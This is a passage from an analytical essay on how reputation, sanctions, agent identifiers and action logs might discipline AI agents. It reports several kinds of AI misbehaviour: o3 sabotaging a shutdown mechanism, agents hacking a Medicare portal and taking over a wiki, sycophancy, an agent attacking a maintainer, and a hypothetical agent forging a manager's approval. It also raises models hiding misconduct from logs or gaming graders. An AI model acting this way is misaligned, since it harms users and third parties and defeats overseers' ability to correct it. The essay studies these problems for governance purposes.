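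After 40 questions, some groups kept the program's record and others started again without one. Keeping the record raised the share of consultations with another well-informed copy by about five percentage points for Qwen3-32B and four for Gemma 4 31B. Accuracy did not detectably change (−1.3 points on a 100-point scale for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma). With Qwen, the record made a copy only slightly more likely to see an answer better than its own (21% of consultations instead of 19%). When the two answers differed, the copy switched to the other one only about a quarter of the time, which limited how much it could gain from better screening.

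An outdated record may be worse than none. Halfway through a further test with a smaller model, Chu and colleagues gave the useful passages to different copies. Groups with the old record then scored 1.5 points lower than groups with no record, although the test's main planned comparison was inconclusive.

All these reputations depend on names. In Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrary groups, such as Blue and Gold, spent ten rounds dividing points among themselves. Each agent then divided ten more points between itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other. Most of the 15 OpenAI models in the main experiment favoured their own group after watching its members favour one another. They still did so when the group labels were hidden, but when the same two members also had new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models.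 A new name therefore erased an agent's reputation, as in Friedman and Resnick's theory.

When the labels were visible, most models also favoured strangers who carried their own group's label. In another version, the candidate from the agent's own group had always been stingy to the agent, and the outsider had always been generous. With labels hidden, the eleven stronger models favoured the outsider, and the four smallest favoured the candidate from their own group. Judging a stranger by its group's record makes more sense when the label names a model version, because all instances of a version share the same weights.

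### Signed records and sanctions in a simulated town

A society can also punish offenders directly, and a reliable record should make that easier. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested this in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. They chose Grok because in an earlier simulation, Emergence World, a town of ten Grok agents had turned violent and lost all of them within four days. Agents could work, talk, vote, or commit any of four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

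The researchers first had the software sign every action cryptographically and store it in a permanent record, but they didn't use the record. Three towns with signatures averaged 8.7 crimes, and three without averaged 12.3. Crime counts in individual towns ranged from 0 to 33, so the difference is weak evidence that signatures reduced crime. An unused record meets the second of the plumber's conditions but not the fourth.

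The researchers then let victims and witnesses report crimes. If the software could prove a report, the offender lost Influence, a score that affected its pay. The software proved 21 of 50 reports (42%) in towns without signatures and 36 of 39 (92%) in towns with them. Most of this gain was built into the simulation, because a signed entry always counted as proof. For unsigned crimes, the researchers had set the chance of proof to match police figures from New South Wales, such as 30% for a punch and 49% for intimidation.

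One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the offender typically committed another crime within about a simulated hour. But Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict.

An agent that cared only about Influence would also have carried on. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough figures, an agent gained 80 points from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report were proven, the average loss would be about 69 points per act. Intimidation would have become a net loss only if agents had reported more than 38% of crimes. Anchor's persistence is therefore weak evidence that language models ignore punishment.

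The other nine agents behaved more as the theory of discipline predicts. In an earlier set of runs, where agents could report crimes only at a police station, these nine committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 when a report might lead to proof, and 9 when they were told in the prompt that it always would. Because agents made only 11 reports in the last case, few offenders could have learned from being punished, and the announcement alone may have deterred crime. But these totals cover only five runs for each arrangement, and the runs varied widely.

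Reporting also put agents at risk. In the same runs, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents who had reported them. Software that blocked the four criminal actions avoided this problem and necessarily stopped all crime.

Public punishment can also affect how the victim treats its group. In one of Chen's experiments, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along. Long afterwards, victims running on GPT-5.6 Terra favoured their group by 2.3 points out of 10 if nobody had responded, 6.1 if the offenders had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded the offenders. Victims running on the stronger models still gave the offenders almost nothing. Chen proposes that agents copy the conduct they see in their group, and that a reprimand shows them what the group will accept.

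The town's record keeper was honest in the earlier runs. In the last set, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and had one organisation run the town's software. A script made this host cheat by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting the evidence and accusing innocent agents. The host let through 71 crimes, upheld none of 42 complaints, and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same tricks failed every time.

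These results follow directly from the rules the researchers wrote, and the researchers have a stake in the results. Two of the three designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed the system that checks its entries. However, they registered their plans in advance and published all their data.

The script did not control how the agents responded to the cheating. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host had upheld none. They could have proposed expelling the host's agents, but none did. Two simulated days may have been too short for the host to develop a bad reputation, and agents running on another model might have become suspicious sooner.

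## Incidents and market evidence: who bears a chatbot's good or bad name

In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, every signed offence was recorded against a named agent. When a real chatbot misbehaves, the public usually knows only the product and the company that runs it. The bad reputation may attach to a model version, a brand such as Grok, the deployer or the developer, and not all of these have something to lose.

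### Names that outlast whoever stands behind them

Suppose the plumber retires and sells his business to a stranger who keeps the name. Customers who don't know about the sale still pay for the plumber's record. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models firms whose only asset is such a name, and shows that people will trade names if customers can't observe the sale.

In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so an owner who hopes to sell the name has a reason to protect it. But Tadelis also proves that good names can't end up only with good owners. Roughly speaking, if they did, customers would trust anyone who held one, so a cheat would gladly buy one. Marvel and Ye (2008) find in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* that good performers also earn less from their reputations during their working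 lives when names are for sale.

An AI company can change the model behind a name without selling anything. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training, so the name covered at least six versions. A user who trusted GPT-4o in April might have been relying on how an earlier version had behaved.

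### Groups that share a name

A group can also share a reputation. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; journal version 1996), Tirole considers groups in which outsiders see only part of each member's record. A customer who has heard nothing bad about a particular member judges him by the group's past behavior.

Suppose that 30% of a town's plumbers are always honest, 20% always cheat, and 50% do whichever pays more. Customers find out that a plumber has cheated half the time, and they give big jobs only to plumbers who are at least 60% likely to be honest.

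- If the opportunists behave, each 100 plumbers include 80 honest ones and 10 undetected cheats. A plumber with no known offences is honest with a chance of 80/90, or 89%. He gets big jobs, so opportunists have a good name worth keeping.
- If the opportunists cheat, there are 30 honest plumbers and 35 undetected cheats. The chance falls to 46%, and a clean record no longer brings big jobs. Opportunists have no reason to keep one, so they go on cheating.

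Tirole shows that one bad year can move a group from the first situation to the second permanently. The people who cheated that year have already damaged their records, so they keep cheating. Customers can't tell newcomers from the rest, so newcomers meet the same suspicion and cheat too, if the older members leave slowly enough. A single year of strict enforcement doesn't return the group to the first situation.

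The same theory explains why a car worker is careful even though no buyer knows his name. Buyers punish the brand, and the company can see who did what and dismisses careless workers. A developer can likewise withdraw a model version that damages the developer's reputation. But the threat of dismissal makes a worker careful only because he expects to be dismissed for carelessness and wants to keep his job.

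### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

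In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The adjudicator interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it a "remarkable submission". The airline had to pay $812.02 ($650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees).

Air Canada, the deployer, therefore took the blame and paid. It gave the tribunal no details of the technology, so the decision didn't harm the reputation of any developer or version. The airline had told Moffatt a year earlier that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but it isn't clear whether it did.

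An $812 order alone is no threat to an airline. If one misled customer in a hundred goes to a tribunal, the airline pays an average of about $8 per wrong answer and keeps some $650 in extra fares from each of the other 99. It would then need another reason to fix the chatbot, such as bad publicity.

### The update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

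OpenAI took the blame for GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It restored the old weights and promised to test for flattery before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release. Users who had acted on the model's bad advice bore any resulting harm.

Users' approval had helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' reaction.

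A reputation built only from such ratings would have favoured the flattering model, much as published death rates favoured surgeons who turned away the sickest patients. Flattery is pleasant in a single reply, and people recognise it more easily when they compare many replies. That may be why OpenAI's earlier trial missed the problem, but the company noticed it within days of the release, when users were complaining openly.

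### Grok's sixteen hours

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the cause was a software update that was active for 16 hours and "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, old code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. xAI removed the code and said it had reorganised the system.

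If xAI was right, the fault was in the software around the model, and another deployer could have used the same weights safely. Outsiders could not easily check this. The episode was also the second of its kind in about two months. PolitiFact noted that Grok had earlier brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. A customer could reasonably hold both episodes against the company, whichever part had failed.

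Two large customers reacted differently. Six days after the outbursts, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, according to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025). The General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, was apparently close to a deal with xAI and dropped it after the outbursts. The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract* attributes this to a Wired report based on emails.

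In September the GSA signed with xAI after all, at 42 cents per agency. GSA (2025) called this its lowest price so far, but rivals had also charged a dollar or less, so the price isn't clear evidence of a penalty. The outbursts seem to have delayed the deal by about two months, but even that is uncertain, because Musk's public quarrel with President Trump in June may also have made officials less keen.

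### OpenAI's agents and a Medicare portal

Air Canada's chatbot and GPT-4o did harm only through what they told users. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from government emails:

- On 19 June, OpenAI had an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, research medical spending. The agent hacked into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and retrieved files, some of them not public.
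- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs.
- On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Government staff saw the message the next day.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, blamed OpenAI for its agent's breach of Medicare, especially for the delay. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Nobody could attribute the breach to a particular agent by name. Customers also learned little from it about the models they could buy, since those had safeguards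 that this agent lacked.

Australian officials had to investigate the breach and secure the portal. The government also set up a taskforce and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans for 2027. Such a law would bind OpenAI's competitors too, so they may suffer for a breach they had no part in, just as group members in Tirole's model suffer for one another's conduct.

The visible change at OpenAI was in how it reports incidents. Outside researchers prompted this by tracing about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki to OpenAI's agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework. It published six reports in mid-September and disclosed four more incidents in October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue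 AI incidents*, notes that the company rated two of the four "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

A company that publishes its own offences risks its reputation, because a buyer who counts reports will think worse of a developer with ten than of a rival with none. But the rival may have looked less hard. If OpenAI had never reviewed those billions of runs, it might not have found the Medicare breach it disclosed. Report counts are therefore poor evidence for screening developers unless every developer has to search and report in the same way.

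### Whether customers left

OpenAI's revenue might show whether customers punished it. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that sales grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, despite a disclosure in July that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. After the September disclosures, annualised revenue stayed near $50 billion for two months, about 20% below the company's target.

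The timing would fit a loss of trust, but the insiders behind these reports gave other reasons. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and growing competition, and does not mention the incidents. GPT-6.2 can't be the whole explanation, because revenue had already been flat for weeks when it came out on 17 November. Competition, the fading appeal of the previous model or the incidents could account for the rest.

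ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in early December, so there was no obvious mass departure. But that total doesn't show how many people cancelled and how many joined. None of these reports compares cancellations before and after an incident, so they can't show whether customers cared.

There is better evidence that customers distinguish between versions. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that GPT-6.2 had 5.9% of spending on models through APIs, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after launch. Early testers had complained that GPT-6.2 was hard to work with. Buyers evidently didn't trust it just because GPT-6 had been good. But they were judging whether it was useful to them, and may care less about harm to strangers.

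### Rankings and incident lists

Most buyers can't test every version, so they rely on public records, some of which list offences. For example, anyone considering GPT-5.6 can find an entry in the AI Incident Database on its deletion of users' files without permission, which OpenAI called an "honest mistake".

Leaderboards record successes as well as failures. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each version of a model. Since voters don't see the names, an old reputation can't sway them, and a new model isn't at a disadvantage for lacking one.

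*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few developers could test many variants privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average. A plumber could get the same advantage by working under 27 names and advertising only the one with the best reviews. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the study.

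The ranked version of a model may also differ from the one people can use. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place, while the version Meta had released to the public ranked far lower. Even when the two versions are the same, the ranking measures only what voters like, so the flattering GPT-4o might well have ranked high.

### An agent with its own account

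Long-running agents can have their own public accounts. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Matplotlib software library, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post attacking his motives and character, as he described in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

The name MJ Rathbun quickly became notorious among programmers. The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh and called the project a social experiment. The operator stayed anonymous, so their own reputation was not damaged. The agent had switched between models from several companies, and people did not blame any single model.

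The agent posted an apology, but that is weak evidence of discipline, because models readily apologise when criticised. Its operator could also start another agent under a new name. A lasting account name was enough for other programmers to recognise and avoid this agent, but reaching its operator would have required a link between the account and that person, which depends on how agent identifiers are designed.

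### New versions and old records

Customers would be right to hold a plumber's past against him even after he repaints his van, because he is still the same man. An old model version's record is weaker evidence about its successor, because conduct can change sharply between generations, as it did in Affonso's games. The old record is still some evidence, since the same company may have repeated its mistakes.

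A new version number doesn't seem to clear a bad reputation. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the outbursts, yet in September Senator Elizabeth Warren was still citing them against the Pentagon contract, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025). GPT-6's good reputation, by contrast, did little for GPT-6.2. Two cases are too few to establish that bad reputations last longer than good ones, and the audiences differed, since a senator was judging a company and programmers were choosing a tool.

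Old records can also affect a new version's answers if it reads them. Within days of Grok 4's launch, xAI said that the model, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" posts. An earlier version's offence thus affected Grok 4's answers without changing its weights, and xAI dealt with the problem by changing the model's instructions.

Reports that enter the training text could have a more lasting effect. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with about seven billion weights on text with different amounts of discussion of AI behavior. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers on their tests from 45% to 9%, while documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

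Tirole's newcomers start to cheat because customers already suspect them. A language model could pick up its predecessors' bad conduct from written accounts even if every customer trusted it. Publicity about an offence deters people, but it might make a later model slightly more likely to repeat the offence. However, the experiment used far more documents than a single incident would normally produce, so the effect of ordinary news reports could be very small. Developers can filter out such reports or add accounts of how a model should have behaved.

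## Legal and technical proposals: agent identifiers, action logs and whom they discipline

An agent identifier is a marker attached to an AI agent so that others can tell which agent acted and on whose behalf. It could supply the missing link between an account like MJ Rathbun's and the person who runs it. An action log would record what the agent did, when, and under whose authority. Both would make it easier to hold people accountable for what their agents do, but it is less clear that they would discipline the agents themselves.

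### What an identifier would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history. The proposed ID consists of a unique string of characters and a set of attributes, which might include the developer's safety documentation, a list of earlier incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created.

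The ID attaches to an instance, usually one chat session. Its first part identifies the system and its second part identifies the instance. If the deployer changes the underlying model, the first part should change too, so that customers can see that a familiar product now runs on a different model.

The links between agents would help investigators. Suppose a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and it starts a dozen sub-agents with different deployers to make the calls. The phone company records each calling agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do this already by tracing internet addresses, though it might take longer.

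An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one in a deployer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures, which already protect websites, can deal with much of this, but they can't show that an ID's attributes are accurate. A user can also paste the text of an old session into a new one, creating an instance with the same history and a clean ID.

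An instance may last only a few minutes, so its record will seldom be long enough to help the next customer. The ID is useful mainly because it points to the records of the version and the user, which are informative. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, in areas such as large payments and contact with people. For example, a service might limit how many requests it accepts from agents without IDs, without blocking them entirely.

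### Standards in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agents at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, mentions a session called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF holds to explore a subject before deciding whether to set up a working group, so a finished standard is probably some way off.

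Another session dealt with OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another. According to Flanagan, engineers have not always distinguished the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy. The difference matters when an agent starts a sub-agent, because the service has to check what each one is permitted to do.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) is one engineer's draft submitted to the IETF, which accepts drafts from anyone. It was due to expire on 22 November unless renewed. Under the proposal, every request would carry an Agent-ID and an Owner-ID, which names the person or organisation accountable for the agent. An agent would need a new Agent-ID if its owner sold it, so nobody could quietly buy its reputation the way people buy firms' names in Tadelis's model.

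After each action, software would sign a record of it and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the record. The next record would include that code, so if the operator later edited or removed a record in the middle, the codes would no longer match. Removing the newest records would leave the rest of the chain intact, so somebody outside the company has to keep the latest code. Matching codes also don't prove that a record was true when it was made.

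Many companies connect agents to their data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, credits MCP with a July 2026 release that lets a company decide centrally which agents can use which systems. But a company that knows an agent had access to the payments system may still be unable to find out what the agent did there and who authorised it.

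### Logs that European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require developers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime, whether or not the industry agrees on a log format. Developers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk category covers uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts.

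These duties were to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for the products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Hood claims that a high-risk action without a recorded evaluation would itself break the Act. That seems too strong, because the Act requires records of events but doesn't prescribe identifiers of this kind. An agent that orders food for a restaurant would normally fall outside the high-risk category. Whether it kept a useful log would depend on its deployer, and perhaps on what its suppliers or insurers demanded.

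### One fraudulent order

Suppose such an agent may spend up to $1,000 without asking a manager. On a Friday night a freezer fails, the restaurant needs $4,000 of food by morning, and no manager answers. The agent writes a false approval in the manager's name and orders from a wholesaler, which delivers on credit. On Monday the restaurant refuses to pay, and the log shows that the manager never approved the order.

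The log can affect later conduct by four routes.

| Route | Who acts on the log | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking | The wholesaler and other suppliers | The agent can no longer order from them |
| New instructions or permissions | The restaurant, as deployer | The agent receives different text, or software refuses some of its orders |
| Retraining | The developer | A later version has different weights |
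| Anticipation | The agent, before it orders | It does not forge the approval |

Blocking the agent is a form of screening. Even without an identifier, the wholesaler could refuse the agent by closing its account, but other suppliers would not know to do the same. With a shared identifier, they can recognise the agent, and the wholesaler can tell the restaurant what happened. This gives the restaurant a reason to be careful, since it needs deliveries. But the model is unchanged, so if the restaurant starts another agent on the same version with the same instructions, that agent may well forge an approval the next time a freezer fails.

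The restaurant can prevent this more reliably by changing permissions. Its software could reject any order above $1,000 unless the manager has signed it with a key that the agent can't use. The agent then can't place the order, whatever it has learned. A new instruction never to sign for a manager is weaker, because it works only if the model follows it. Neither change disciplines the agent, because neither requires it to expect consequences. The prospect of another unpaid bill and an angry wholesaler does discipline the restaurant.

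Retraining has the widest effect, because one restaurant's log can change how a version that thousands of businesses will use behaves. Leibo and colleagues describe sanctions on AI partly as corrective feedback of this kind. But somebody has to send the log to the developer and work out what went wrong. They also point out that an agent may combine a base model from one company, further training by another and data from a third, so it may be unclear which part to correct. Retraining also replaces the model instead of disciplining it, and only the developer has a reputation to protect.

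Retraining could discipline a model indirectly, by making a later version more sensitive to what others will record. But if the grader penalises only the forgeries that show up in logs, the model may learn to keep them out of the logs, much as the late copy of o3 adapted to whatever it believed its grader rewarded.

Consequences discipline the model only if it anticipates them. When the agent considers forging the approval, it has to take into account that the wholesaler will find out and stop deliveries, leaving the kitchen short next month. In Affonso's games, the prospect of later rounds influenced Gemini 3 Pro but apparently not GPT-5 Nano. An agent whose instructions cover only Saturday's breakfast may also have no reason to consider next month's deliveries.

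### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action to the human behind it, as Hood's Owner-ID does. Thick identity picks out a lasting agent with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever chose the action.

They illustrate the second problem with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, they will arrange for one to take the punishment while the other carries on, and the law has to treat them as a single person.

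It is hard to know which case applies to AI agents. The instance that forged the approval may have ended by Monday. The model version is still running, but mostly for businesses that had nothing to do with the order. Another agent may have delegated the shopping and then started a different task.

Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model. Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt said the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models treat the existence of other copies as a kind of survival, though they may also just be responding in kind to a dramatic prompt.

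### A corporation run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a corporation that people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The agents would organize themselves around this legal entity, so no one would have to work out where one agent ends and another begins.

A managing agent would receive a secret digital key and could issue more limited keys to others. One sub-agent's key might let it read prices, and another's might let it spend up to $100. Suppliers would check each key against a public registry. The law would treat anything signed with a valid key as the corporation's own act, so the corporation couldn't argue in its defense that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions. The registry would also name the human owners, which would establish thin identity. The owners would normally lose no more than they had invested,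 but courts could hold them liable for more if they had ordered the wrongdoing or underfunded the corporation.

The argument for thick identity starts from an agent's need for resources, above all computing power, to pursue almost any goal. If a manager gives a powerful key to an agent with different goals, that agent may spend the A-corp's money on those goals or commit offences that lead to its seizure. The manager therefore has reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own. An A-corp that chooses badly runs out of money and closes. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with something to lose.

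The penalty deters an A-corp only if it has enough to lose. Suppose an A-corp can gain $4,000 from a fraudulent order. If a court catches it, it has to return the money and loses everything else it owns. With a one-in-two chance of getting caught, it gains 0.5 × $4,000 = $2,000 on average and loses, on average, half its other assets, so honesty is more profitable only if those assets exceed $4,000. With a one-in-four chance, they have to exceed $12,000. Good logs raise the chance of getting caught and so reduce the capital an A-corp must have for the penalty to deter it.

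The corporation's assets can include the value of its future business, but that value shrinks if the corporation is about to close. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take out the money and close it. If the managing agent can see this coming, it is in the same position as a seller about to leave a darknet market. Selection doesn't help either, because it favours corporations that make money, and those will be the honest ones only where courts catch the dishonest ones.

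Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei to create AI-run corporations, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026.

### Three objections

Arbel and colleagues argue that if an agent changes its plans when the consequences change, the law can influence it, whether or not it feels anything. This is their reply to critics who may say that the approach treats software as if it had desires and fears. They have put a simulation online in which readers can vary the legal penalties and watch how real models respond.

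The reply deals with the philosophical objection but leaves an empirical question, and the results so far differ between models. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, one agent kept offending through 54 sanctions, though it may have had more to gain than to lose by offending. A model that responds to a penalty stated in its prompt may also not look for penalties that the prompt leaves out.

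Another worry is that an agent might behave well only until it is powerful enough not to have to, and that an A-corp would help it gather the money to reach that point. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that it is better for it to do so where courts can see and confiscate them. A lawful way to prosper also makes rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps would have reason to defend a legal order they profit from.

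This argument is fair for agents that courts can still overpower, but a clean record is poor evidence of what an agent will do once courts can't overpower it. Kreps and colleagues' Ruth also had a perfect record until too few rounds remained to make it worth keeping. A limit on how much an A-corp may own would address this problem more directly than its reputation could.

The last objection is that successful A-corps could own much of the economy and leave people with little influence. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go to someone, quite possibly a few AI companies, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money. They also suggest licences that tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record. But if A-corps did leave people with little influence, voters and governments might lack the power to impose these remedies.

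### Should only people answer?

Many lawyers would hold people responsible rather than agents. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that hire people through job platforms to carry out parts of a crime, perhaps without the workers realising. He would make users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, even if they had no bad intent, and punish anyone who deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards. Developers would be responsible for harm to the public. He finds holding the agents themselves responsible "unsatisfying" in practice.

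Arbel and colleagues object that people can't supervise every decision they delegate. They argue that if a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, it would be absurd for the law to punish only Walmart, because the company may have had no way of knowing this would happen, while the employee could have chosen not to kill.

But the comparison assumes that the agent, like the employee, will respond to the threat. It also leaves out that a developer can retrain a model and a deployer can take away its permissions, whereas Walmart can't rewrite an employee's character or make it physically impossible for him to misbehave. Holding people liable may therefore work better for AI agents than it does for employees, at least where the law can reach those people. In the restaurant case, the wholesaler can sue the restaurant, which can then fix its software.

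Leibo and colleagues expect that victims will often be unable to hold a person liable for an agent's actions. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers may keep running after its owner dies, or its owner may hide behind shell companies. Even if victims find the owner, the owner may argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's decision. They draw on Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave's business dealings and limit his own liability to that amount. A modern government could require an agent to have registered capital or insurance.

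Such a fund would compensate the victim even if it didn't affect the agent's conduct, and it wouldn't require an AI-run corporation (A-corp). Hadfield and colleagues note that existing law on negligence, property and companies may be enough, and that legal personhood could let people evade liability by shifting it onto an agent. An A-corp's distinctive benefit would be to discipline the agents that run it, but the evidence for that is still weak.

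### The price of a new identity

A plumber who wants to escape his past has to move away, find new customers and leave his friends, and he still has the same face and fingerprints. Leibo and colleagues call this "identity friction" and point out that it almost disappears with software. A penalized agent can copy itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company can start a new one without its debts. It can also copy itself before cheating, then cheat under one name and keep good records under the others.

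Friedman and Resnick proposed making newcomers pay dues when names are easy to replace. For agents, a registry could demand a deposit with each new identity and keep it if the agent cheats. An operator with ten names would have ten deposits at stake. An honest operator would get the money back, but a small business might not be able to afford the deposit.

Leibo and colleagues also suggest recording which agent created which, so that a copy inherits some of its parent's reputation, and putting new agents on probation. In one version of their scheme, an agent could operate only if a supervisor or organisation vouched for it. Whoever vouched for it would share the penalty if it caused harm, and so would have a reason to watch it. But blameless members of the group could also suffer, as in Tirole's model.

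If a registry ties each agent to a person, people who need money might sell their credentials to agents, which could then pass as human. Leibo and colleagues therefore favour non-transferable identities.

For screening, a change of name matters less if the identifier also includes the model version, because the version's record still applies to the renamed agent. The new name hides only the part of the record that came from the agent's instructions, its memory and the person running it.

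### Privacy and pseudonyms

The person running the agent also stands to lose privacy. Flanagan gives the example of a woman who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If she visited a website herself, her visit would show that she had looked at flights, but the agent's request could reveal her health, budget and plans.

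If an agent shows every service the same identifier, those services can combine what they know about its user, as advertisers do with cookies. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might rank users by their agents' records and unfairly refuse to serve some of them. Governments could demand to know who is behind an agent, and hackers could steal the list of agents' users, as they stole South Koreans' identity numbers.

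Hadfield and colleagues describe a partial answer from a workshop in August 2026. An agent's owner registers with an independent registry and receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier" for the agent. Like a number plate, it means little to a passer-by, but the registry can trace it to a person. Suppliers decide how much to check. A napkin seller might ignore the identifier, while a bank might ask for proof of how much the agent is allowed to spend. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive details and release them only through a proper legal process if the agent does harm.

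In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that the holder shows a different identifier to each party. The wholesaler and the butcher would know the restaurant's agent by different strings, so they couldn't combine their files on the restaurant. Each could build up its own history with the agent, but they couldn't warn each other about the forged approval. Pairwise identifiers protect the restaurant by stopping records from spreading, but reputation depends partly on that spread.

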